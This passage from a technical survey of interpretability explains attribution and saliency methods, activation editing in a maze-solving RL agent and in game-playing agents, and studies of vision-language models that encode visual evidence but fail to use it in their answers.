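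People also have trouble using saliency maps to tell which features a classifier relied on. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the 2017 paper that introduced concept vectors, describes an experiment with classifiers trained on pictures that had captions written on them. The researchers knew whether each classifier relied more on the picture or the caption. Participants who saw its saliency maps identified the more important one 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that some maps revealed a classifier's reliance on backgrounds, but people asked to identify defective classifiers relied mainly on the predicted labels and made little use of the maps.

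### The same scores for opposite behaviour

Attribution scores can be mathematically correct and still not show what would happen if a feature increased. For example, the single-input networks f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x² both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 1. Integrated gradients and SHAP scores have to add up to the difference between these outputs, so both methods give the input a score of 1 in each network. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −2, so raising the input slightly would increase f's output and decrease g's.

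*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) generalises this to methods whose scores are complete, in the sense above, and linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of each model's scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. For sufficiently flexible families of models, using such scores to predict how a model would respond to a change in a feature can be no better than random guessing.

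The theorem doesn't show that trained networks usually behave like g. If the output is close to linear between the baseline and the input, the scores do indicate the effect of a small change, but the scores alone can't show whether the output is close to linear. Running the network on a changed input or activation measures the effect of that particular change, but not of larger or smaller ones.

### Estimating an intervention with a gradient

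Attribution patching combines the two approaches by using gradients to estimate the results of many interventions at once. Activation patching measures these results directly, but needs a separate run for each activation it replaces. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP\** that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

To derive the estimate, let a be a unit's activation in the original run and a′ its activation in a run on another input. Let L(a) be the measure of interest, such as the difference between two answers' scores, as a function of this one activation. The true effect of the patch is L(a′) − L(a). Near a, a first-order approximation gives

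L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a,

so the estimated effect is

L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a.

One run on each input gives a and a′ for every unit, and one backward pass through the original run gives all the slopes. If a′ is zero, the estimate is activation times gradient with the opposite sign.

The approximation fails when the slope changes substantially between a and a′. In the toy network, the stripes unit has a value of −0.2 before its ReLU for the faintly striped zebra. Replacing this with +0.83 from a clearer picture raises the score by 3 × 0.83 ≈ 2.5, enough to reach the tie point. But the ReLU is flat at −0.2, so attribution patching before the ReLU gives an estimate of 1.03 × 0 = 0 and misses the unit whose increase corrects the mistake. If we patch the unit's output after the ReLU instead, the estimate is 0.83 × 3 ≈ 2.5, which is correct.

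Attention weights have a similar problem because they flatten out near 0 and 1. Suppose a weight is σ(z), where σ is the logistic function, and L is 4σ(z). If z is 6 in the original run and 0 in the other, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5 and the true effect on L is −1.99. The slope of L at z = 6 is only 0.0099, so multiplying it by the change in z gives an estimate of −0.06, about 34 times too small. If z goes from 0 to 6 instead, the starting slope is 1 and the estimate is +6, about three times too large.

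Kramár and colleagues address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, which gives the right answer in this example, −1.99. They also describe errors from cancellation. If a unit raises L by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, the total effect is 0.10. Estimating the indirect part as −0.99, a 10 per cent error, would reduce the estimated total to 0.01. To reduce such errors, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates. They recommend choosing promising units with attribution patching, then testing them with activation patching.

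### Measuring what hidden units contribute

An active unit, like the grass unit in the toy network, may have no effect on the answer. Melander and colleagues' method, CODEC, therefore analyses contributions instead of activations. It applies integrated gradients to hidden units, which gives each unit a share of the output score. In the toy network, with a baseline of zero, these shares equal the activation-times-gradient scores because the upper part is linear.

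Melander and colleagues computed these contributions for ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and summed them over all positions to get one number per channel. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions. Each of its entries represents a "mode", a group of channels that tend to contribute together. The modes matched individual classes better than entries learned from activations did, especially in the middle layers.

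They tested the modes by removing channels. For the class "black widow", they removed the most important channels from the two modes that best matched it. Removing 2 per cent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but hardly affected other classes. Across all 1,000 classes, choosing channels by contribution required fewer removals than choosing them by activation. Choosing by contribution also worked better on a vision transformer, though removing channels was less effective there than in ResNet-50.

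CODEC can reveal that an active unit suppresses an answer, because contributions can be negative even when activations can't. In early layers, channels that contributed strongly in favour of an answer in some places tended to contribute strongly against it in others, but this relationship weakened in later layers.

For a misclassified image, CODEC explains the label with the highest score, which is the wrong one. In the zebra example, it would identify the spots unit. It would assign no contribution to the inactive stripes unit, although raising that unit's activation would correct the label. CODEC and the sparsest corrective change would therefore identify different units, and both results would be correct.

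Melander and colleagues also trace a mode back to the picture by following the gradient from the output to the pixels, but only through the mode's channels, and multiplying the result by the pixel values. This gives a separate map for each group of channels, whereas ordinary saliency combines all the channels in one map. For two modes associated with violins, the maps highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, including in pictures of other classes.

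### From a raised unit back to the picture

In a vision transformer, the patch where a unit is most active may not contain what activated it, because attention moves information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a sparse-autoencoder unit they call "Despair". In one picture it was most active on a patch of bare floor, but a pile of spilled pills elsewhere had activated it. The unit responded only when the picture contained both spilled pills and a frowning face.

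Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) treats a unit's activation as the output to explain and divides credit for it among the image patches. Of the several attribution methods tried, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention worked best. To test the scores, the researchers started with a blank image, inserted the original patches in order of importance, and measured how quickly the unit's activation returned. Patches chosen by attribution restored it faster than the patches where the unit had been most active.

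Han and colleagues also examined 100 units per layer by hand in the image model CLIP. The mismatch between where a unit was active and what activated it was rare in early layers and most common in layer 22, where it affected about 14 per cent of the units. These judgments were subjective. Insertion also has a weakness, because a mostly blank picture is unlike any image the network was trained on.

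A corrective change can show that a unit has to increase, but not whether the expected feature in the picture affected it. CaFE could be used to check this by attributing the unit's activation to the picture. If the unit is inactive, its activation and slope after the ReLU are both zero, but one could attribute the value before the ReLU instead. In the toy network, the faint stripes raised this value from −1 to −0.2, but it had to exceed 0 to activate the unit.

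The attribution to stripes is therefore 0.8 for the first photograph and 0 for the second, where the animal has no stripes. This distinguishes the two photographs, which the corrective change could not do. In the first, the network responded to the stripes too weakly, while in the second there were no stripes to detect. The method works only if information about the stripes reaches the unit's input. If an earlier layer had already lost it, the attribution would be 0 for both photographs, and someone would have to look at them to tell the two cases apart.

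Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, use attribution to decide which activations to correct when a network misclassifies a photograph. They take the activations from the last convolutional layer, which form a grid of cells, and score each cell by how much the prediction falls when they weaken it and its neighbours. They call these scores approximate Shapley values, although each comes from a single removal, as in occlusion. They then replace the highest-scoring cell with one from a set of 20 correctly classified images, choosing a cell that is similar and makes the right label more likely. They repeat this until the label is right, or stop after 100 rounds.

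The replacement cells come from real images, so the network can produce each one, but the combination may still be off-distribution. In one example, the network mistook a cactus wren for a roadrunner. The cells that supported the wrong answer were around the head, and the replacements that led to the right answer were around the foot. Those replacements came from other photographs, so the result doesn't show that the network missed the wren's own foot.

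Zhang and colleagues evaluated the resulting maps with insertion tests. On bird photographs with ResNet-50, their maps scored 43.0, compared with 36.4 for Grad-CAM and 35.4 for integrated gradients. The scores show that the highlighted regions matter to the classifier, but insertion tests don't test whether replacing those regions explains the original mistake.

### Choosing between the methods

Saliency maps are most useful when nobody yet knows what to look for. Delzer and Bender describe a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, which earlier researchers had discovered using attribution maps. A concept list drawn up in advance could easily have left out copyright tags, and a corrective change to numbered neurons wouldn't have shown where in the image to look. A saliency map highlights the corner, and it can be made for any prediction, even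 when the right answer is unknown. Testing whether the tag affects the prediction then requires changing the tag.

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | How does the difference from a baseline divide among the inputs? | Baseline, gradients | Several gradient passes | Shape of the input dominates the map |
| SHAP | What does each feature add on average? | Baseline, outputs | Many runs, usually a sample | Can't show the effect of a small increase |
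| Grad-CAM | Where are the channels that favour a class active? | Convolutional layer, gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Coarse, and ignores inactive channels |
| Occlusion | What does the output lose without a region? | Fill-in for the region, outputs | One run per region | Misses redundant evidence |
| Attribution patching | Roughly what would replacing each activation do? | Second input, gradients | Two forward passes and one backward | Saturation and cancellation |
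| CODEC | Which groups of units drove the output? | Many images, no labels | Gradients for every image, plus training an autoencoder | Inactive units get no credit |
| CaFE | Which patches activated a unit? | Sparse autoencoder, gradients | Forward and backward pass per unit | Inactive units need extra treatment |
| Saliency-guided replacement | Which cells, if replaced, correct the label? | Right label, reference images | Up to 100 rounds | New evidence comes from other images |
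| Corrective change | What would have to rise or fall? | Right label, sometimes a concept list | A search for each image | Can't show whether the feature was in the input |

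## Moving the goal in a maze-solving agent

Unlike a classifier, an agent that acts over many steps can fail by navigating competently to the wrong place. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a simulated mouse that is rewarded for reaching cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper-right 5 × 5 corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse often heads for that corner anyway. Either the network doesn't detect the cheese, or it detects the cheese but doesn't pursue it. The experiments favour the second explanation, although nobody has run the most direct test of it on the mazes where the mouse goes wrong.

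### When the mouse ignores the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It takes a picture of the whole maze and gives a probability to each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has no memory. Only one route connects any two squares, so the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner at the square where the routes to them separate. Mini and colleagues call this the decision square.

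The mouse reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the training corner. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy: from the cheese to the corner, from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line, and between those same two squares along the maze's path. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased.

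Mini and colleagues show two mazes with the same straight-line distances but a longer route to the cheese in one of them, where the mouse is far less likely to go for it. The cheese is equally visible in both, so a failure to detect it is unlikely to explain the difference. This is a single pair of mazes, but longer routes also made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese in all 13 networks they compared, each trained with a different-sized cheese region.

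### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels. Each is a 16 × 16 grid of activations covering the maze, which makes 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels' activations for different cheese positions and found 11 channels whose high activations moved with the cheese. Channel 55, for example, is positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere.

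To check what else these channels carry, they used activation patching to copy the activations of all 11 channels from a run on one maze into a run on another. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square 40 per cent of the time when the cheese was in a different place, and 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

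As a control, they swapped 11 other channels chosen at random. They measured the effect differently here, by averaging the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese channels. But 70 per cent of their effect remained when the positions matched, so they probably carry other information. According to *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the online post that preceded the paper, the project's supervisor, Alexander Turner, had expected stronger results. Averaging over every square may hide large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

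### Changing one activation out of 32,768

Next, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at a spot with no cheese and let the rest of the network run normally. The mouse often went to that spot and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this works, they took the cheese out of the maze and targeted each square in turn. For a target n steps away, they calculated

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n),

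where π₁ to πₙ are the probabilities of the correct move at each step. On 13 × 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone. It averaged 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels. They chose the sizes of these edits to make them work as well as possible.

P is an average per step, not the rate at which the mouse reaches the target. If P is 0.647 for a target ten steps away, the mouse has a 1.3 per cent chance of walking straight there, and at 0.695 the chance is 2.6 per cent. The success rate is higher because the mouse can also arrive after a detour, but P doesn't measure it. The nearest thing to a success rate is one researcher's off-the-cuff estimate of about 50 per cent for the top left of the largest mazes and 14 per cent for the bottom right, with about 11 activations edited.

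With seven of the channels edited at +2.3, P fell as the target's distance from the route to the upper-right corner grew, but it stayed higher than without the edit. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues didn't find.

We learn more about the original mistake from the failures than from the successes. Mini and colleagues put in the same +5.5 wherever the target was, so a weak signal from the lower layers can't explain why the mouse went to some targets and not others. The later layers must respond less to a signal far from the usual route. They probably treat real cheese the same way, in which case the mouse would ignore distant cheese even if the network had detected it. An isolated +5.5 may be off-distribution, though, so it would be better to copy in the activations that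 real cheese produces. The researchers did this in some mazes and got a similar result. The mouse went to targets near the training corner and ignored those far away.

### A location or a drive?

The original post described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". One reader asked why the channel wasn't instead part of the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief should change when the cheese moves. A researcher replied that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a spot that normally coincides with the cheese. By this definition, a channel that encodes only a location can still be part of the motivation.

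Much of this disagreement is about words. In the terms Melander and colleagues borrowed from neuroscience, "belief" describes the channel's receptive field and "motivation" describes its projective field, and a channel has both. But the researchers' more substantive reason was that several channels hold the location of the cheese and seem to make the mouse more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions. For instance, editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze.

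The structure of the network favours the belief interpretation, at least for channel 55. At this depth, each activation depends on only part of the picture. According to the original post, a pixel in the middle of the picture can affect a 10 × 10 block of the 16 × 16 grid, and a pixel in the top-left corner only a 5 × 5 block. In a large maze, the activation at the cheese therefore can't reflect a mouse or a fork on the far side. Whether the mouse pursues the cheese depends on the length of the route, so the network must compute at least part of that decision in later layers.

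Another intervention supports the same conclusion. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations with the mouse at the start of a maze, once with cheese and once without. They subtracted the second set from the first to get what they call the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes the mouse behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Random numbers of similar size made its behaviour incoherent instead. Adding the cheese vector had no effect, though it should have made the mouse keener for cheese if the vector represented a drive. Grietzer had suggested that the vector changes whether the network detects cheese at a given spot, in which case adding it would do little when the cheese was already visible.

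Adding a maze's own cheese vector is a poor test of whether the mouse ignores the cheese because the signal is too weak. If the network missed the cheese, the activations recorded with and without it would be nearly identical, and the vector would be close to zero. A vector from another maze where the mouse pursued cheese in the same place would avoid this problem. The vectors transfer between mazes if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position.

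Two experiments could test whether channel 55 encodes the cheese's location or a drive to pursue it. The easier one would use many mazes with the cheese in the same place but different walls, so that the mouse pursues the cheese in some and ignores it in others. If the channel encodes only the location, its activation at the cheese should be the same in both groups. If it encodes a drive, the activation should be lower when the mouse ignores the cheese. This would also be the most direct test of whether the network failed to detect the cheese.

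The other experiment needs a new agent, trained to approach cheese in mazes with green walls and avoid it in mazes with red walls. Researchers would then raise a cheese channel's activation at an empty spot. If the channel signals where the cheese is, the mouse should approach that spot in green mazes and avoid it in red ones, but if the channel encodes a drive towards cheese, the mouse should approach the spot in both. This test can't distinguish the two possibilities in the existing agent, because training never gave that mouse a reason to avoid cheese.

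### Channel 121 and the way up

Another researcher searched the last convolutional layer of the same network for the cause of the wrong turns by comparing two mazes that differ by a single wall. The route to the cheese starts upwards in one maze and to the right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two. In random mazes with the cheese in the training corner, the way to the cheese was almost certainly up when the channel's total activation was above 30.

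With the cheese elsewhere, the same reading was unreliable, but the mouse still followed it. At decision squares where the total exceeded 30, the mouse went up about 95 per cent of the time and usually missed the cheese. Channel 73 does the same for moves to the right. When it was high, the mouse went right in 98 per cent of cases wherever the cheese was. Those moves always led towards the cheese when it was in the training corner, but when it was elsewhere, 33 per cent of the cases were moves towards the cheese and 65 per cent towards the corner.

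The researcher then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, up from 40 per cent without the edit. In 15.7 per cent of the mazes, it found the cheese only with the edit, and in 3.5 per cent only without it. Zero is an ordinary value for this channel, so the edit doesn't put the network in an especially unusual state.

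In these mazes, channel 121 was an excessive activation. But the choice of mazes makes this result less informative, because a mouse that starts in the bottom left rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right. Weakening any signal for "up" should therefore help, whatever caused that signal. The experiment shows that channel 121 pushes the mouse upwards, but not that the network mistook the corner for the cheese. Testing the same edit on mazes where the cheese lies above the mouse would show how much it harms performance there, and zeroing random channels would show how much of the gain is specific to channel 121.

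Channel 121 also differs from channel 55 in that it favours a move rather than following an object. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes channels that favour moves in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Some of them are active on squares from which the agent would move in a particular direction. Raising the activation of such a channel could correct a wrong move without showing anything about which objects the network had detected.

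### When a low activation marks the target

In the maze agent, positive activations mark the cheese. Negative values seem to matter much less, since smoothing them out in channel 55 made little difference to the edits. A 2026 follow-up found a different arrangement in a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, that plays Heist. In this game, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening locks on the way to a gem.

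In the Heist agent, the same channels respond to all the keys, at different levels. Activations are strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise to near zero once it has collected the object there. Over one episode, one channel's average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8.

To test whether the agent uses these markings, the researchers set the activations to zero in chosen regions of a cross-shaped maze. This blocked no paths, but the agent avoided those regions and always went to one they had not edited, even when they rearranged the objects. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

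Raising an activation from −12 to 0 therefore removed a target instead of adding one. Such an activation would still count as "insufficient" in a search for a corrective change, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had failed to detect an object there, because it had detected one. The sign of an activation has no fixed meaning, since the next layer can multiply it by a negative weight.

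Adding the same number to every activation in a layer also changed which key the agent took first. In a maze without locks, the agent normally took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 made it take the green key first 94 per cent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52 per cent of the time. A constant carries no information about where the green key is. The likely explanation is that activations are ordinarily higher later in the game, when the blue key has gone, so raising them imitates that stage. This doesn't explain why lowering them favours the red key. Most of the results also come from one saved version of one network.

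### What saliency maps show about game-playing agents

As with the stripes and grass in the toy network, a saliency map can't distinguish cheese that the network missed from cheese that it detected and ignored. If the cheese did affect the next move, some maps wouldn't show whether it attracted or repelled the mouse. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small region of the screen and score it by

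S = ½‖u − u′‖²,

where u and u′ are the agent's action scores before and after the blur. Squaring removes the sign.

Greydanus and colleagues' maps did suggest things that were hard to see from behaviour alone. In Pong, an agent preparing its winning shot depended on its own paddle and hardly on the ball. They concluded that it had memorised a sequence of moves that beat its predictable opponent. They also trained agents on screens with added pixels that revealed an expert's move, and the maps helped non-experts notice that these agents were relying on the wrong features.

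Researchers rarely check such interpretations. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps, only three of which had further experimental evidence. They tested some claims of their own by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, a gap in the wall was highly salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. They expected the saliency to follow the gap when they moved the bricks sideways, but it didn't. This shows that the agent's response depended on where the gap was, much as the mouse's response to cheese does. They didn't measure where the agent aimed, so it may still have aimed at some gaps.

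In saliency maps for an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, so the score did matter, as the maps suggested. But the score's saliency stayed about the same throughout, so it did not indicate how much harm each change would do.

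Saliency maps can predict behaviour better when researchers average them over many screens and compare agents. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Breakout agents trained with four algorithms. Agents trained with two of the algorithms had about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for the other two. Changing the colour of the bricks made the first group fail almost completely and left the second unaffected. Changing the colour of the wall and score display affected neither group. In a version of Pong with two balls, agents also tended to play the ball with the higher saliency. The intervention on the bricks establishes that the first group relied on them, but the maps indicated which agents would fail.

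Recognising an agent's goal from a single saliency map is much harder. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained Ms. Pacman agents to eat dots, hunt ghosts, survive or lose a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people which goal an agent had. With saliency maps, people were right 22.5 per cent of the time, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and their most common answer was wrong for every goal. With videos of the agent in a similar situation, they were right 53 per cent of the time. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports that in an easier test, where people predicted a Pacman agent's next moves, plain screenshots helped them as much as saliency maps did.

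Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that saliency maps of agents remain hard to verify because nobody knows the true mechanism inside the agent. They rebuilt the Atari console to let gradients pass through it, so researchers can compare an attribution with a fully known mechanism. Because that mechanism is the console's and not the agent's, the comparison can expose a faulty attribution method but can't confirm what a trained agent relies on.

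Researchers still have to change the agent or its input to do that. *Understanding RL Vision* combined the two approaches on an agent for the platform game CoinRun. The researchers first analysed which features the agent responded to, then edited its weights to blind it to particular hazards. They checked the analysis by seeing which hazards the edited agents ran into.

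## Visual evidence that vision-language models encode but do not use

Suppose a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, is shown a photograph of a red traffic light and answers "green". Either the model never encoded the colour, or it encoded the colour and didn't use it. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and estimates that most errors of two such models are of the second kind. The estimate is based on what a probe can read. When researchers try to make models use the encoded evidence, they correct far fewer errors than the estimate suggests.

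### From patches to an answer

A vision encoder computes a vector for each patch of the picture. A small network converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same form as a language model's word vectors. The language model receives the visual tokens, followed by the question. In each layer, attention lets every position use information from the positions before it. The vector at the last position determines the first word of the answer.

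Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so nothing from the question reaches the visual tokens, which come before it. If a probe reads "red" from the tokens covering the traffic light, that information can't have come from the wording of the question. The model also can't update those tokens once it has processed the question, so the text positions have to retrieve the colour from them as they are, and this retrieval can go wrong.

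### Reading a colour from the visual tokens

A language model normally scores every word in its vocabulary from the final layer's vector at the last position. The "logit lens" applies the same scoring to vectors from earlier layers. Veikherman and colleagues' probe, VELens, applies it to each visual token inside a box around the object, and checks how the right answer ranks against its competitors:

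score = competing words ranked below the right answer / all competing words.

If "red" ranks 40th in the whole vocabulary at some patch, and nine of ten other colours rank lower, the score is 0.9. VELens averages the scores over the patches in the box to get one number per layer. A logistic regression, trained on photographs with known attributes, predicts from these numbers whether the colour is present. A second probe predicts whether the visual tokens represent the object itself, and an error counts as "encoded but unused" only if both probes are positive.

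Veikherman and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. The best combination of probes had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5. On the questions the models got wrong, the probes detected the evidence for the right answer in 84.4 per cent of cases for LLaVA and 70.0 per cent for Qwen.

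The regression takes only one number per layer as input, so it has little capacity to work out the colour itself. But VELens uses a box supplied by human annotators, while the model has to find the traffic light itself. "Encoded" here means that a simple probe can recover the information when it is given the location.

### Bounds for an imperfect probe

The probe sometimes finds evidence that isn't there and sometimes misses evidence that is. To allow for this, Veikherman and colleagues make two altered copies of each picture, neither of which changes the right answer. In one they add noise to the object, and in the other they blur everything except the object. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the model encoded the evidence. Let D be the share of errors in which the probe finds evidence in the original picture, D₋ the share in the noisy copy and D₊ the share in the blurred copy.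 Their theorem is

1 − (1 − D)/(1 − D₋) ≤ μ ≤ D/D₊.

In an example with 100 errors and round numbers close to LLaVA's, the probe finds evidence in 84 of the original pictures, 30 of the noisy copies and 88 of the blurred ones. The lower bound is 1 − 16/70 = 0.77 and the upper bound is 84/88 = 0.95. Veikherman and colleagues report lower bounds of 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen.

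The lower bound comes from limiting how many errors can lack the evidence. It assumes that when the model didn't encode the evidence, the probe outputs "none" at least 70 per cent of the time, as it does on the noisy copies. The probe output "none" for only 16 of the 100 errors, so at most 16/0.7 ≈ 23 of them can lack the evidence. The upper bound similarly assumes that the probe detects at least 88 per cent of the evidence that the model encoded.

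I would not trust the 70 per cent to carry over, because noise destroys misleading clues along with real ones.

The visual tokens on a fire engine may favour "red" because fire engines are usually red, even if the model didn't encode the colour of this one. Suppose the model encoded the colour in only 60 of the 100 errors. If the probe detects it in all 60 and wrongly counts the typical colour as the actual one in 24 of the other 40, it finds evidence in 84 cases, as before. The lower bound is still 77 per cent, although the true share is 60 per cent.

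One check would be to look for evidence of the wrong answer too. If the probe found "green" as readily as "red" in the same traffic light, finding "red" would be much weaker evidence that the model had encoded the light's color. Veikherman and colleagues don't report this check.

### Blue bananas

A model can't correctly name the colour of an unusually coloured object by guessing its typical colour. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten models 493 pictures of things like blue bananas. The models often answered with the usual colour, "yellow". For each picture, the researchers measured how far the model's activations differed from those for a normally coloured version. In eight of the ten models, the average differences for right and wrong answers were within 10 per cent of each other. Linear probes could also read the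 altered colour from early layers about equally well for right and wrong answers.

This makes it unlikely that the models failed to detect the change. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested whether the encoded colour affects the answer by copying activations from the run on the yellow banana into the run on the blue one. In the nine models they tested this way, the answer changed from the actual colour to the usual one in 60 to 84 per cent of cases. Copying activations only at the visual tokens produced most of this effect, while copying them at the text positions produced almost none.

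But this experiment turns right answers into wrong ones, so it shows that the models rely on the visual tokens when they answer correctly, but not whether the tokens held a usable "blue" when the models answered "yellow". Pushing the activations towards the actual colour tests this more directly. Doing so improved results by at most 3.8 per cent and made some worse. A language model in a medical triage test showed a similar gap between what probes could read and what interventions could correct.

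### Raising attention to the object

Veikherman and colleagues tried to correct errors by making the text positions attend more to the object. Before each layer turns its attention scores into weights, they add 2 to the scores of the visual tokens inside the box, which multiplies those tokens' weight relative to everything else by e² ≈ 7.4. If a word gave the traffic light 5 per cent of its attention, it now gives

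0.05 × 7.4 / (0.05 × 7.4 + 0.95) = 28 per cent.

The intervention corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12 per cent of the others. It also made 4.74 per cent of the right answers wrong. (Adding 3 instead of 2 raised this to 9.99 per cent.) LLaVA got 39.2 per cent of the questions wrong, so if these rates apply to LLaVA, the intervention would correct about nine of every 100 answers and make about three right ones wrong.

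The difference between 25.2 and 12 per cent fits the probes' diagnosis. It would also appear if, in the errors with detectable evidence, the wrong answer had only narrowly beaten the right one, which was also a possibility with the LSTM's verb errors. Some corrections need no evidence, because with 11 colours to choose from, changing a wrong colour to another at random would give the right answer one time in ten. Raising attention to a random region of the same size would help separate these explanations, but Veikherman and colleagues report no such control.

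In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) compared a similar intervention with four alternatives. They made pairs of pictures that differ only in a small region, such as a traffic light that turns red, and asked three models whether a request like "Can I cross now?" was safe. The models judged 78 unsafe pictures to be safe. In 61 of these cases, they correctly answered a direct question such as "Is the traffic light red?" In 54 of those cases, the model also answered correctly for the safe version of the picture, which a tendency to answer "yes" would not explain.

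In 59 cases where a model detected a hazard but did not judge it unsafe, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues increased the attention from the text after the image to the visual tokens that most strongly pushed the model towards "unsafe". This corrected 32 verdicts, while none of the four alternatives corrected more than 18.

The choice of intervention therefore matters. But choosing tokens that push the model towards "unsafe" could also make it label safe pictures unsafe, so the number of corrections means little unless we also measure how often that happens.

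Stricter controls are possible. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* changed models' answers about an object's location by shifting the activations at the word for the object along a spatial direction.

As controls, *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) tested a push of equal length along the wrong axis and a push along the right direction at a different word. Neither had much effect, so the result depended on both the direction of the push and the word where it was applied.

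Raising attention also requires knowing which region matters. *SAGE* (2026) raises attention to regions that another model estimates, and attributes one of its failures to a poor estimate, which can shift attention from the real evidence to irrelevant tokens.

### Darkening the rest of the picture

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used the model's attention to choose the image region. They worked with pictures in which people had marked the part containing the answer, such as a line on a receipt. In deeper layers, the marked part received more attention than the rest of the picture, even when the model answered wrongly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models detected the evidence but did not use it.

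The attention weights don't fully support that claim. A model can attend to the right line of a receipt and still misread a digit, in which case it never encoded the right answer.

Their remedy starts by finding the layers whose attention best matches the marked regions in about 100 examples. For a new question, they average the attention in those layers, smooth it into a mask with values e between 0 and 1, and darken the picture where attention was low:

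new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5e) × old pixel.

A pixel with a mask value of 1 stays the same, and one with a value of 0 loses half its brightness. The model then answers the question again with the new picture. Across eight models and four sets of questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points, and a score that gives partial credit rose by 6.83 points. Simply telling the models to pay attention to the visual evidence made almost no difference to exact matches.

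This changes the input rather than the activations. The vision encoder processes the darkened picture from scratch, so the highlighted text may be easier to encode as well as easier to use. We therefore can't tell from the gain whether the model had failed to encode the text or failed to use it.

Liu and colleagues had technical problems extracting attention from the four LLaVA and InternVL models, half of those tested, so they darkened those models' pictures using attention from Qwen2.5-VL. Exact matches rose by an average of 5.8 points for these models and 5.5 points for the other four, whose pictures they altered using each model's own attention. The largest gain, 11.1 points, was for a LLaVA model using Qwen's attention. Highlighting the right region evidently helps, but it helps about as much when we have no evidence that the model had found the region itself.

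### Suppressing and raising attention heads

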